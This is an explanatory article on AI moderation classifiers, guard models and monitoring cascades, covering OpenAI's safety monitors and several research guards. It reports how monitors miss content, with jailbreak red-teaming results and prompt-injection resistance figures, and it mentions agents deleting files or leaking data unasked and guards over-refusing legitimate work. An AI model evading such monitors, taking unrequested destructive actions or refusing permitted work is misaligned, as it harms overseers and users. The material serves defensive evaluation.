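| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safety training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safety training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% sounds poor, but exact-match scoring is severe. A model that gets seven labels right and one wrong earns nothing for that text. Suppose there are eight policies, and the model is right about 91% of the time on each, with independent errors. The chance that all eight labels are right is then

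0.908⁸ ≈ 0.46.

On the same assumptions, Safety Reasoner would be right about 92% of the time on each policy, and gpt-oss-120b about 87%. The 14-point gap between the two versions of the larger open model would then be only 4 points on a single policy.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so eight is only an example. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing text can produce several wrong labels at once. With eight policies, a score of 46.3% could mean an average accuracy of 93% per policy if no text has more than one wrong label, or much lower accuracy if many texts have several wrong labels. The score also doesn't separate missed violations from wrongful flags, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many posts would need review.

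Training on policies clearly helped, adding 14 points to the larger model's score and 12 to the smaller one's. OpenAI calls it surprising that such small models did better than GPT-5-thinking, but that result is less certain. The 20b model leads by 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives neither the number of test texts nor a margin of error.

OpenAI also scored the private test against its own labels. If the models learned how OpenAI's experts interpret rules, some of that advantage would disappear on a game forum's policy. The public results fit this explanation, because the same training raised F1 by only 2.5 to 4.2 points, and GPT-5-thinking beat both open models on ToxicChat. But the public tests may also be easier, leaving less room for improvement. The larger open model did no better than the smaller one on either public dataset, so the smaller one may be enough for an operator with a simple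 policy.

OpenAI found that each policy added to a single call causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. The forum could check its policies in separate calls, but the model would then have to process the post and write out its reasoning once per policy.

### When a post contains instructions

A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is checking. LlamaFirewall reduces this risk by withholding web pages and other tool output from its judge. An operator can't do that with gpt-oss-safeguard, because the suspicious text is what the model has to classify.

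OpenAI trained the model to give the system message, which holds the policy, priority over the user message, which holds the content. One test used user messages designed to make the model produce a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger version of the model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller version 51.2%. Both did worse than the gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from, which resisted 78.0% and 63.9% of the time, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why.

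These were chat tests, so they don't show how often instructions in a forum post could stop the model from flagging it. They do suggest that the smaller model in particular needs a separate check for embedded instructions, such as PromptGuard in LlamaFirewall.

### Filters first, or judgement after delivery

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The user guide suggests that thousands would probably be enough. The judge is therefore most useful when a harm is new, the rules are still changing, or examples are scarce. An operator could begin with the judge, have people confirm its labels, and train a classifier on those labels once the rules stop changing.

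The other limit is time and compute. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute, which adds about 19% (16/84) to the compute needed for everything else. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its probe cascade, but that system covers far fewer harms, and 16% is the highest figure OpenAI reports. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks actually occur.

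OpenAI saves compute mainly by running small, high-recall classifiers first. For biology and self-harm, these classifiers identify content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard can do something similar with Osprey, an open-source rules engine from the online-safety group ROOST. Osprey handles clear cases with fixed rules, calls the model for ambiguous ones, and records which rule called the model and the model's output.

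OpenAI also delays some judgements. The user receives the reply immediately while Safety Reasoner checks it in the background, and OpenAI can intervene afterwards if the content is unsafe. The check still takes as much computation. Delayed checking suits harms that develop slowly. OpenAI's analysis of biological threats, for example, assumes that an attacker would have to question the chatbot for weeks or months, so stopping the attacker after the first few answers could still prevent the harm. Delay works poorly when a single answer could lead someone to hurt themselves within hours.

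The timing can also depend on the product and the user. Safety Reasoner checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step while the system generates them, and blocks unsafe ones. In the GPT-5 API, OpenAI may withhold a reply from a user it has already flagged until its monitor approves the reply. In other cases, the monitor runs while GPT-5 is writing and interrupts the reply if it detects harmful information. Most users therefore avoid the delay. The longest waits fall on flagged users, who as a group are more likely to need the check, though any flagged by mistake must also wait.

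### A topic filter in front of a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can browse the web and carry out tasks, gives the most detailed account of such a cascade. The cascade covers biological weapons and checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies.

The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a reasoning model, which assigns the reply to a category in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The category determines whether the user receives the reply. General scientific explanations are low risk. Practical help with modifying or growing a self-replicating organism is high risk, even though vaccine researchers need it too. The most serious category is help that has almost no use except in making weapons.

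OpenAI's filter detects whether a question concerns biology, which is easier than detecting harm, as the classifiers in earlier examples tried to do. This also keeps the filter independent of the policy. If OpenAI decides to permit more questions about growing viruses, it can change the monitor's policy without retraining the filter, because the questions still concern biology. The disadvantage is that harmless biology questions, such as homework, also trigger the second stage.

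OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content in data that resembled real traffic. It then tested the monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases labelled by biologists.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
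| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% |

The filter's performance affects how many messages reach the monitor. If 20,000 of a million messages (2%) concern biology, the filter catches 19,200 of them. At a precision of 73.7%, it escalates about 26,000 messages in total, or 2.6% of traffic, compared with 1.1% for the harm classifier in the first section's example.

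Multiplying the two recall figures (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) gives a rough estimate that the cascade catches about 80% of dangerous content, because the figures come from different data. The monitor would probably catch more than 83.8% of ordinary dangerous content, since its test included examples chosen because they had fooled it before. The filter might catch less than 96% if attackers disguised the subject. The cascade also has several chances to detect the same exchange, since it checks both the message and the reply.

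The monitor's precision is low because OpenAI favoured recall and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses. If half of the difficult test examples were harmless (OpenAI doesn't give the share), the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. The rate for ordinary biology questions should be far lower, but researchers whose work is close to the boundary could often be wrongly flagged.

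OpenAI used the same filter and monitor for GPT-5 without testing their accuracy again, although GPT-5 has a different mix of users and conversations. It did hire people to attack the whole system through a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted these into six types and examined ten of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were marking errors. This is encouraging, but 60 examples of six types are weaker evidence than 60 unrelated attacks. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found a possible way past the monitor, but it made the answers much worse.

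The UK's AI Security Institute had more success, finding seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent over four rounds of testing. OpenAI fixed all seven. The institute could read the monitor's policy and written reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't, and OpenAI says this made weaknesses easier to find. An operator who faces determined attackers therefore has a reason to keep the detailed policy private, even though publishing it would help honest users understand the rules.

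### The arrangement for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still using an expanded form of the cascade in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers that scan all conversations for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content.

The first tier now combines updated topic classifiers with new classifiers that use the chatbot's activations. Content flagged by any of them goes to the second tier. The combination should miss less than either type alone, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that the two types make fairly different mistakes. It also sends a larger share of content to the second tier.

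The second tier, a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, blocks replies in high-risk categories. OpenAI reports that the reasoner was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, a general model, in offline tests.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check while Astra is writing. If activation classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore delays the reply instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each chatbot, whereas it could move the text-based monitor from ChatGPT Agent to GPT-5 unchanged.

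Astra also has a delayed check for actions the agent takes that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. This monitor examines Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, and it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. This is the main weakness of delayed judging for agents, because stopping a conversation doesn't restore a deleted file. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause anything, because the requests have no identifier that links them into one conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring comes at a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

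SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the chatbot and its safeguards together. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to allow 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Because the test covered the whole system, it doesn't show how much of either change came from the monitor rather than Astra's training.

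In cybersecurity, the standard settings block much legitimate work. To decide what to repair first, defenders demonstrate how software flaws could be exploited. Astra completed only 2.4% of these tasks with the standard settings, and 92% with the more permissive configuration that OpenAI offers to approved defenders. Accounts that repeatedly reach a risk threshold can get stricter settings or a review, sometimes by staff.

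### Fourteen languages, tested with exam questions

The technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard includes results in 14 languages, but they don't measure how well the models apply a policy. OpenAI had the models answer professional translations of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, in chat, and it notes that this does not directly assess classification.

At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model answered 85.3% of questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The smaller model answered 52.6% correctly in Yoruba. These gaps suggest that the models work less well in some languages, but recall can't be calculated from them. Recognising a threat may take less knowledge than answering a law exam, but slang and coded language may make it harder. Only tests of classification itself, such as those researchers have run in African languages, can show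 how recall differs between languages.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high added 6.6 points to the smaller model's score in Yoruba and 3.4 in Spanish. An operator could inexpensively test whether a higher setting also improves the labels in languages where the model is weaker. The user guide recommends sending unclear cases to people, particularly where regional or language differences matter.

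None of this helps with messages the judge never receives. OpenAI doesn't report the topic filter's recall by language, but an operator who builds a similar cascade can measure it with a few hundred translated questions on the subject. The questions don't need to be dangerous.

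## Small guard models that accept changing rules

gpt-oss-safeguard can apply new rules but takes several seconds per check, while a static guard is fast but limited to fixed categories. Since 2025, several research groups have built guards of 2 to 8 billion parameters that take the operator's rules as input and aim for the speed of a classifier. Some of them do answer in under a second. How closely they follow the rules is less certain.

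### What fixed categories miss

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules from more than 150 published policies, including laws, company codes of conduct and professional standards. (Its dataset is separate from the PolyGuard model mentioned earlier.) On rules from the EU AI Act, F1 ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma 2B and OpenAI's text-only moderation service to 67.9% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, with a median of 37%.

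| Guard | F1, EU AI Act | F1, EU data protection law | F1, finance | F1, messaging platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 6.0% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 13.0% | 16.1% | 23.7% | 33.1% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 28.3% | 43.6% | 64.1% | 39.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.8% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 49.7% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 50.8% | 74.5% | 85.9% | 76.8% |
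| Granite Guardian 3B | 67.9% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 71.1% |

Fixed categories probably explain much of this pattern. A guard trained to detect violence and self-harm has no category for, say, a plan to score citizens by their social behaviour, which the AI Act restricts. Switching to a newer version of a guard doesn't necessarily help. Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 2 on the rules of messaging platforms but far worse on both European laws.

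Even the best result on the AI Act is weak. About half of the examples break a rule, so a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 67%. Granite Guardian caught 79% of the violations, and its F1 implies that it also flagged slightly more than half of the harmless examples.

Language models built most of the dataset. A software agent collected the policies, and GPT-4o condensed them into more than 1,000 rules. Models with little safety training then wrote examples that broke a given rule, and a second prompt produced harmless examples on the same topics. The shared topics make the test difficult, because a guard can't judge an example by its topic alone. Kang and colleagues added variants with attacks designed to mislead a guard.

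The labels therefore depend on what a model was asked to write. An attempted violation may turn out to be legal, or GPT-4o may have dropped an exception when it condensed the law. Such errors make it hard to interpret a gap of a few points between two guards, but they can't explain scores near zero. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would still score about 90%.

### Two tests of whether a guard uses its rules

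DynaGuard, released in 2025, takes a list of rules together with the conversation and can return either an immediate verdict or a verdict with an explanation. It was trained on DynaBench, which pairs each conversation with its own rules, nearly 14 on average and as many as 91. The 4-billion-parameter version takes about 0.23 seconds per check.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, designed two tests of whether such a guard bases its verdicts on the rules. The first changes only the order of the rules. It uses 2,000 examples in which exactly one rule decides the correct label, and compares each guard's accuracy on the original and reordered lists. Reordering doesn't change the correct label, so a guard that applies the rules should return the same verdict.

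The second test deletes the rule that made a text unsafe. If a text breaks only rule 4 and the operator removes that rule, the guard should change its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Same verdict after reordering | Switched to "safe" after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (general model) | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% | 82% |
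| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% | 36% |

Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points but raised the accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, from 60.7% to 67.1%. With either model, an operator who moves a rule to the top of the list for tidiness could change verdicts without meaning to.

The deletion result is more serious for a policy library. If the game forum from the previous section dropped its rule on cheating, a guard like DynaGuard-8B might keep removing many of the same posts. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard-8B's specialised training weakened its ability to apply written rules.

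That conclusion may be too strong, because the deletion test is easier for a model that rarely flags anything. With all the rules present, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9%, so it was letting most violations through. Some texts may also break a second rule that remains on the list. Li and colleagues ran both tests to motivate their own guard, but any operator can repeat them by reordering the rules in a library or deleting them one at a time, then counting how many verdicts change.

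### Reasoning in ten internal steps

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent in both tests, but it took about 8 seconds per check. Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to keep this gain in consistency without writing out the reasoning. RealGuard is designed to do the same for fixed categories.

A model that reasons in writing turns its internal state into a word, then takes that word as its next input. LPG skips the word. A small trained network, Proj, converts the internal state hₜ directly into the next input:

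next input = Proj(hₜ).

LPG takes four such steps to work out what the user wants and six to compare this with the rules. It then writes only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". The operator learns which rule to examine if the verdict seems wrong, but can't read the ten steps that led to it.

The training data consists of about 40,000 examples from public collections. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, received the correct answer to each and wrote out reasoning that justified it. Training then minimises four penalties:

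loss = 2 × verdict + 10 × state + 1 × reasoning + 0.5 × summary.

The verdict penalty is large when the answer is wrong. The state penalty measures how far LPG's internal states are from those it would have after processing the written reasoning, especially at the point where the verdict begins. Removing the part that applies at that point reduced accuracy by nearly 20 points. The reasoning penalty preserves the model's ability to reason in words. The summary penalty requires the internal steps to contain enough information to reconstruct a short summary of the user's intent and the relevant rules. Li and colleagues also varied and shuffled the rule lists during training so that LPG couldn't learn to rely on a rule's position.

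The researchers tested LPG on a harder version of DynaBench, in which they had reordered many of the lists and deleted some of the decisive rules. All the guards ran on the same type of processor, one check at a time.

| Guard | Accuracy | F1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.5% | 53.2% | 0.24 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 71.8% | 56.6% | 1.09 s |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 65.0% | 55.1% | 7.02 s |
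| LPG, ten internal steps | 72.2% | 58.8% | 0.87 s |

Without any internal steps, LPG's accuracy was 68.1%, so the steps add about four points. Written reasoning reached 73.1% but took nearly five times as long. Compressing the reasoning into internal steps therefore kept most of its accuracy gain on this test.

LPG's advantage over DynaGuard is less clear. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.5% for LPG and 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but nearly all of that gap comes from the other test in the average, which has a single decisive rule. LPG scored 96.9% on that test after training on about 7,500 examples from the same collection. On the original DynaBench, DynaGuard-4B had the higher F1, 69.9% against 61.3%. On records of web agents' actions, which LPG had not trained on, the two scored 77.9% and 77.0%, while GPT-4o scored 87.8%. Small guards still seem to have trouble with unfamiliar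 policies.

### A quick verdict, with reasoning in reserve

LPG takes the same ten steps for every message, however simple. SingGuard, which checks both text and images, can stop after a single word. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, describe three modes. Fast mode gives a verdict and the rule that applies. Slow mode goes through the active rules one by one in writing before it decides. Hybrid mode begins with "safe" or "unsafe" and continues only if the model's confidence in that word is too low:

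confidence = p(chosen word) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)).

This works like a cascade in which one model serves as both stages.

Researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group trained SingGuard on roughly 3.1 million examples. Many pair the same content with different rules and change the label to match. For instance, a text that breaks a rule becomes acceptable when the rule gains an exception. A further round of training rewarded complete answers, with 80% of the reward for the correct verdict and 20% for naming the correct rule. The researchers excluded each answer's opening word from this update because the written reasoning had tended to justify that word instead of checking it.

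Bai and colleagues built their own test of changing rules. In half of the cases, the rules reverse the content's usual label.

| Content and rules | Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, hybrid | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful, still forbidden | 52.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Normally harmless, still allowed | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Normally harmful, now allowed | 73.8% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
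| Normally harmless, now forbidden | 38.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Average accuracy | 64.7% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Mean delay | not reported | 0.43 s | 0.67 s | 7.28 s |

SingGuard follows new prohibitions much better than the general model but is slightly worse at allowing what the rules allow, so part of its higher average seems to come from being stricter. Even in slow mode, it missed 43% of the content that only a new rule forbade. An operator who adds a rule about an unusual subject can't assume that SingGuard will enforce it.

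Hybrid mode keeps about 85% of slow mode's advantage over fast mode and adds only a quarter of a second. If the delays were measured on the same mix of content, the cascade formula implies that SingGuard wrote out its reasoning in roughly 3% to 9% of cases, depending on how long the opening word takes.

Like GuardChain, hybrid mode can't correct a confident error. Such errors could easily occur with a new rule, since most of the model's training may lead it to label the newly banned content "safe" with high confidence. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence scores may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar content.

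On two multilingual collections of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of SingGuard had an average F1 of 88.7%, compared with 87.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B in its strict setting. The labels in those collections are fixed, so the results don't show how well SingGuard applies a new rule to a message in Arabic.

### Learning when reasoning is worth its cost

AdaGuard is trained to decide when to reason (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, *ADAGUARD*, 2026). It was built at the American bank Capital One, where some of a guard's decisions may need explaining. The model gives a separate verdict on each rule. In its automatic mode, it first labels each rule easy or hard to judge for the given message, then writes out reasoning only for the hard ones.

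To teach the model the difference, the researchers compared two verdicts on the same message and rule, one with reasoning and one without, and based the reward on whether the reasoning helped.

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if the rule is hard to apply, +0.8 if it is easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

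A correct verdict without reasoning on an easy rule earns 1.0, and unnecessary reasoning lowers the reward by 0.2. Another model also scores the quality of the reasoning, but a high score can't offset this penalty. Without the comparison in the reward, AdaGuard soon reasoned about nearly every rule. With the full reward, it reasoned about 37% of the rules and was about as accurate.

The test set contains 12,291 messages with an average of 6.6 rules each.

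| Guard | F1, changing rules | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6% | 2.34 s |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 79.4% | 6.73 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 8.12 s |
| Gemma-4-26B (general model) | 88.8% | 3.91 s |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.64 s |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2% | 7.45 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 88.2% | 11.55 s |

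Automatic mode performs as well as constant reasoning in about two thirds of the time, but at 7.45 seconds it is still much slower than a classifier. Compared with no reasoning, it adds 1.6 points of F1 and almost 5 seconds. Most live chat operators would probably choose the mode without reasoning. Gemma-4-26B, a general model, was more accurate and faster than automatic mode, so AdaGuard's main advantage over it is lower memory use.

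Reasoning also introduces errors. Near the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for but changed about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of only about 6%.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues produced the test with the same automated process as the training data, but they set aside entire categories of harm for it. One person checked 82 of the process's written explanations and agreed with the automated evaluator about the final answer in 93% of them. The check was small, and real companies' policies could be vaguer or contradict one another. Kazemi Rad also co-wrote the DynaGuard paper, so the researchers are less likely to have set up DynaGuard badly for the comparison.

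### Selecting a branch of the policy library

The guards described so far process every rule on the list. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges the rules in a tree and gives the guard only one branch. The tree has 73 end points, or leaves, under four headings: content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. To review an agent's action, Jev-Guard might choose privacy, then a particular law, then apply the rules stored there. Operators can edit the tree without retraining the model.

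Jev-Guard is a 2-billion-parameter model that writes no text at all. It converts the action into a vector v, converts the name of each available branch c into a vector e(c), and scores how closely they match:

score of c = γ × (v · e(c)),

where γ is a constant set in training. Because the score uses the words of the name, a new branch needs no new output in the network. But renaming a branch can change which one the model selects.

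Hu and colleagues trained the model on about 378,000 labelled examples and used a smaller set to train it to choose a route through the tree. On 7,033 test cases, its verdicts were correct 93.7% of the time. A model of the same size that writes its answer scored 93.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Excluding branch selection, that model took about 514 milliseconds per case, compared with 58 for Jev-Guard. A complete Jev-Guard review averaged 240 milliseconds, including 88 to select a branch, 71 to apply its rules and 75 to decide whether the agent may act. Hu and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and caution that the systems had different prompts and training histories.

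Accuracy varied widely between tasks despite the high average. Jev-Guard detected security flaws in matched pairs of computer functions 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 39% of the time on 107 cases about HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

Jev-Guard also followed edited rules unevenly. Hu and colleagues changed rules such as how long a company may keep data, then tested 30 actions whose correct label changed and 30 whose label stayed the same. Jev-Guard has two outputs that can express a verdict. One chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and it was correct both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 changed actions. The other chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", and it was correct both times for all 30, but it wrongly flagged six actions that kept data for a permitted 14 days. An operator who edits a rule could therefore get two contradictory answers.

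The paper's largest time saving comes from the final check, which decides whether the agent may act. In simulated agent tasks, this check reduced the mean review time per task from 4.80 seconds with an LLM judge to 1.33 seconds. But it doesn't use the selected branch's rules, so editing them doesn't change what the agent may do. Hu and colleagues deliberately separated the guard's harm label from the decision to allow an action, because an analyst may have good reason to save a phishing email that the guard correctly labels as harmful. The agents completed fewer normal tasks with the faster check than with the judge. Neither let through a policy violation, so the test can't show which protects better.

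### Ten rules at once, or the two most relevant

Suppose the pharmacy from the first section has ten rules of about 60 tokens each. It can put all ten in every prompt, or it can first search the library and give the guard only the two rules that best match the message. For a 20-token message, the guard would process about 620 tokens in the first case and about 140 in the second.

Searching such a short library may save no time, because a model processes its input tokens largely in parallel, and Jev-Guard took longer to select a branch than to apply that branch's rules. Retrieval would save more time with hundreds of rules, or with a guard that writes out its reasoning about each one. Accuracy is the better reason to use retrieval here. OpenAI found that each extra policy in a call reduces accuracy, and the order of the rules can have less effect when there are only two.

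However, the search sometimes misses the right rule, so the guard can catch fewer violations than it would with the full list. Suppose 1,000 messages each break one of the ten rules, and the guard catches 85% of them with the full list and 90% when it receives two rules that include the right one. If the search is right 93.1% of the time, a rough guide based on Jev-Guard's accuracy in choosing a branch, the guard receives the right rule for 931 messages and catches about 838 of them. It has no basis for flagging the other 69, because they break neither of the rules it receives. With the full list, it would have caught 850.

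If r is the share of messages for which the search finds the right rule, a₂ the guard's recall with two rules and a₁₀ its recall with ten, retrieval improves recall only when

r × a₂ > a₁₀.

In this example, r would have to exceed 85/90, or 94.4%. The 93.1% may be too high an estimate for a pharmacy, because Jev-Guard also receives a statement of which kind of review the caller wants. But retrieving two rules makes the search more likely to find the right one.

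When retrieval misses the decisive rule, the guard judges the message without it, as in Li and colleagues' deletion test. A guard that follows its instructions well will then pass the message. DynaGuard-8B often flagged the text anyway in that test, so a guard like it may still catch the message. Retrieval errors therefore matter more as guards get better at following rules.

They can also cause wrongful blocks. For the parent's question about paracetamol, the search might return the rule against poisoning and the rule on maximum doses but miss the one that permits safety questions about children, so the guard would block the question. Storing each exception in the same entry as the rule it modifies prevents this. The pharmacy can also include its few most serious rules in every prompt.

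Another option is to check all ten rules separately, so that their order can't matter. SingGuard can do this in parallel without processing the message ten times. But at a false positive rate of 1% per rule, the guard would flag up to 10% of harmless messages.

The pharmacy can measure r by writing a few dozen test messages for each rule and counting how often the search returns that rule. It should test in every language its customers use, because a search that matches English messages to English rules may fail on a message in Yoruba unless the pharmacy translates the rules or the message first.

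## Fast classifiers built for many languages

A first-stage filter that works only in English can't be relied on to send a harmful Yoruba message to the judge. Four recent projects tried different ways to make this filter multilingual. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trains a model on labelled examples translated into 12 languages and relies on it to apply what it learned to 87 more. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a classifier trained on artificial examples translated into every language it covers. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates each message into English before judging it. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is a tiny classifier trained on Singaporean writing, which often mixes several languages in one sentence.

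| System | Parameters | Languages | What gets translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST-Large | 560 million | 100 | Training examples, into 12 languages |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 or 4 billion | English and 46 others | Training examples, into all 46 |
| X-Guard | 3.7 billion | English and 132 others | Every message that isn't in English |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.85 million, plus an OpenAI model | English, Chinese, Malay, some Tamil | Nothing |

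### How a classifier can work without labels in a language

Cross-lingual transfer means training a classifier in one language and using it in another. It depends on a model that has already learned from unlabelled text in many languages. The model converts each sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even if they are in different languages. CREST uses XLM-R, which covers 100 languages.

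Suppose a simple classifier gives a message with vector v the score w · v + b, where w and b come from training on English examples. If the Javanese translation of the message has the vector v′, its score differs by

w · (v′ − v).

When the two vectors are close, their scores are also close, even without any labelled Javanese examples. When the underlying model represents a language poorly, the difference between the vectors can push harmless messages above the threshold or harmful ones below it.

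Tan and colleagues show that a classifier's performance can depend heavily on the embedding model, which converts text into vectors. They trained the same small classifier on the output of six multilingual embedding models, using texts that included almost nothing written purely in Tamil. On Tamil text, the classifier had an F1 of 66.6% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 3.8% with Cohere's embed-v4.0.

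### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

To choose their training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages and averaged the XLM-R vectors for each one. An algorithm grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster, the researchers picked one or two languages with plenty of digital text. Swahili represents a cluster that includes Hausa and Amharic, and Filipino represents one that includes Javanese. Yoruba doesn't appear in the published clusters.

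They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R to classify them as safe or unsafe. For some of the other languages, adding labelled examples in that language would have helped very little. A model trained only on Assamese had an average F1 of 84.7% in Assamese, while one trained only on Hindi, which is in the same cluster, had 83.9%. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

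CREST-Large's average F1 scores vary little across languages, but four of the six test collections contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower its F1 on those. If half the prompts in the other two collections are harmful, a program that flagged every prompt would average an F1 of about 89% over the six, higher than CREST-Large's average in any of the 12 languages tested. The table shows the two kinds of collection separately.

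| Language | Average F1, all six | Average F1, four harmful-only sets | Average F1, two mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Galician | 86.1% | 88.7% | 80.8% |
| Javanese | 86.3% | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| Marathi | 85.6% | 89.5% | 78.0% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 85.9% | 76.2% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 88.4% | 74.9% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 90.0% | 74.2% |

On the harmful-only sets, CREST caught slightly more harmful prompts in Thai than in English. On the sets that include harmless prompts, it scored more than seven points lower in Thai than in English, most likely because it wrongly flags more harmless prompts in Thai, and probably in Hausa too. The six-set average shows little of this difference.

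The same problem affects the evidence for clustering. Across six Indic languages, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.3% and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7%. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model led by only 0.8 points. Training on both languages raised the averages to 87.6% and 87.4%, but scores on both mixed sets fell, so the second language may just have made the model flag more.

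CREST did well on prompts that switch between languages. These prompts were all harmful, so its F1 of 92.5% means that it caught about 86% of them. The same calculation gives 62% for Llama Guard 3 and 36% for DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard.

Bansal and Mishra, of the security company Repello AI, say that CREST is over ten times faster than large guards, but they give no timings. CREST accepts up to 512 tokens at a time. They have released only the smaller version, which has 279 million parameters and an average F1 of 79.1% in Hausa.

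### HaloGuard: translating both sides of the boundary

HaloGuard's training data comes from a written constitution, an approach its developers adapted from Anthropic's classifiers. The constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 narrow subjects. For each harmful subject, a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless ones that use much of the same vocabulary. For example, it might pair a request for help setting a fire with a fire investigator's question about the traces an accelerant leaves. The developers trained Qwen3.5 models on 1.2 million examples, about 37% of them English in origin. Training the smaller model took eight hours on two data-centre graphics processors.

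An early version of the classifier was trained on translations of only the harmful requests. It learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers therefore began translating the harmless requests too. They also told the translating models to preserve slang and rudeness, so that careless messages wouldn't become polished sentences.

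Checking the translations was hardest in the languages with the least data. A second model was meant to confirm that each harmful request kept its meaning in translation. In an Amharic trial, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, leaving only filters for refusals and for the repetitive text that one model often produced in Yoruba. African languages supply 8.4% of the training data, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no test results for any of them.

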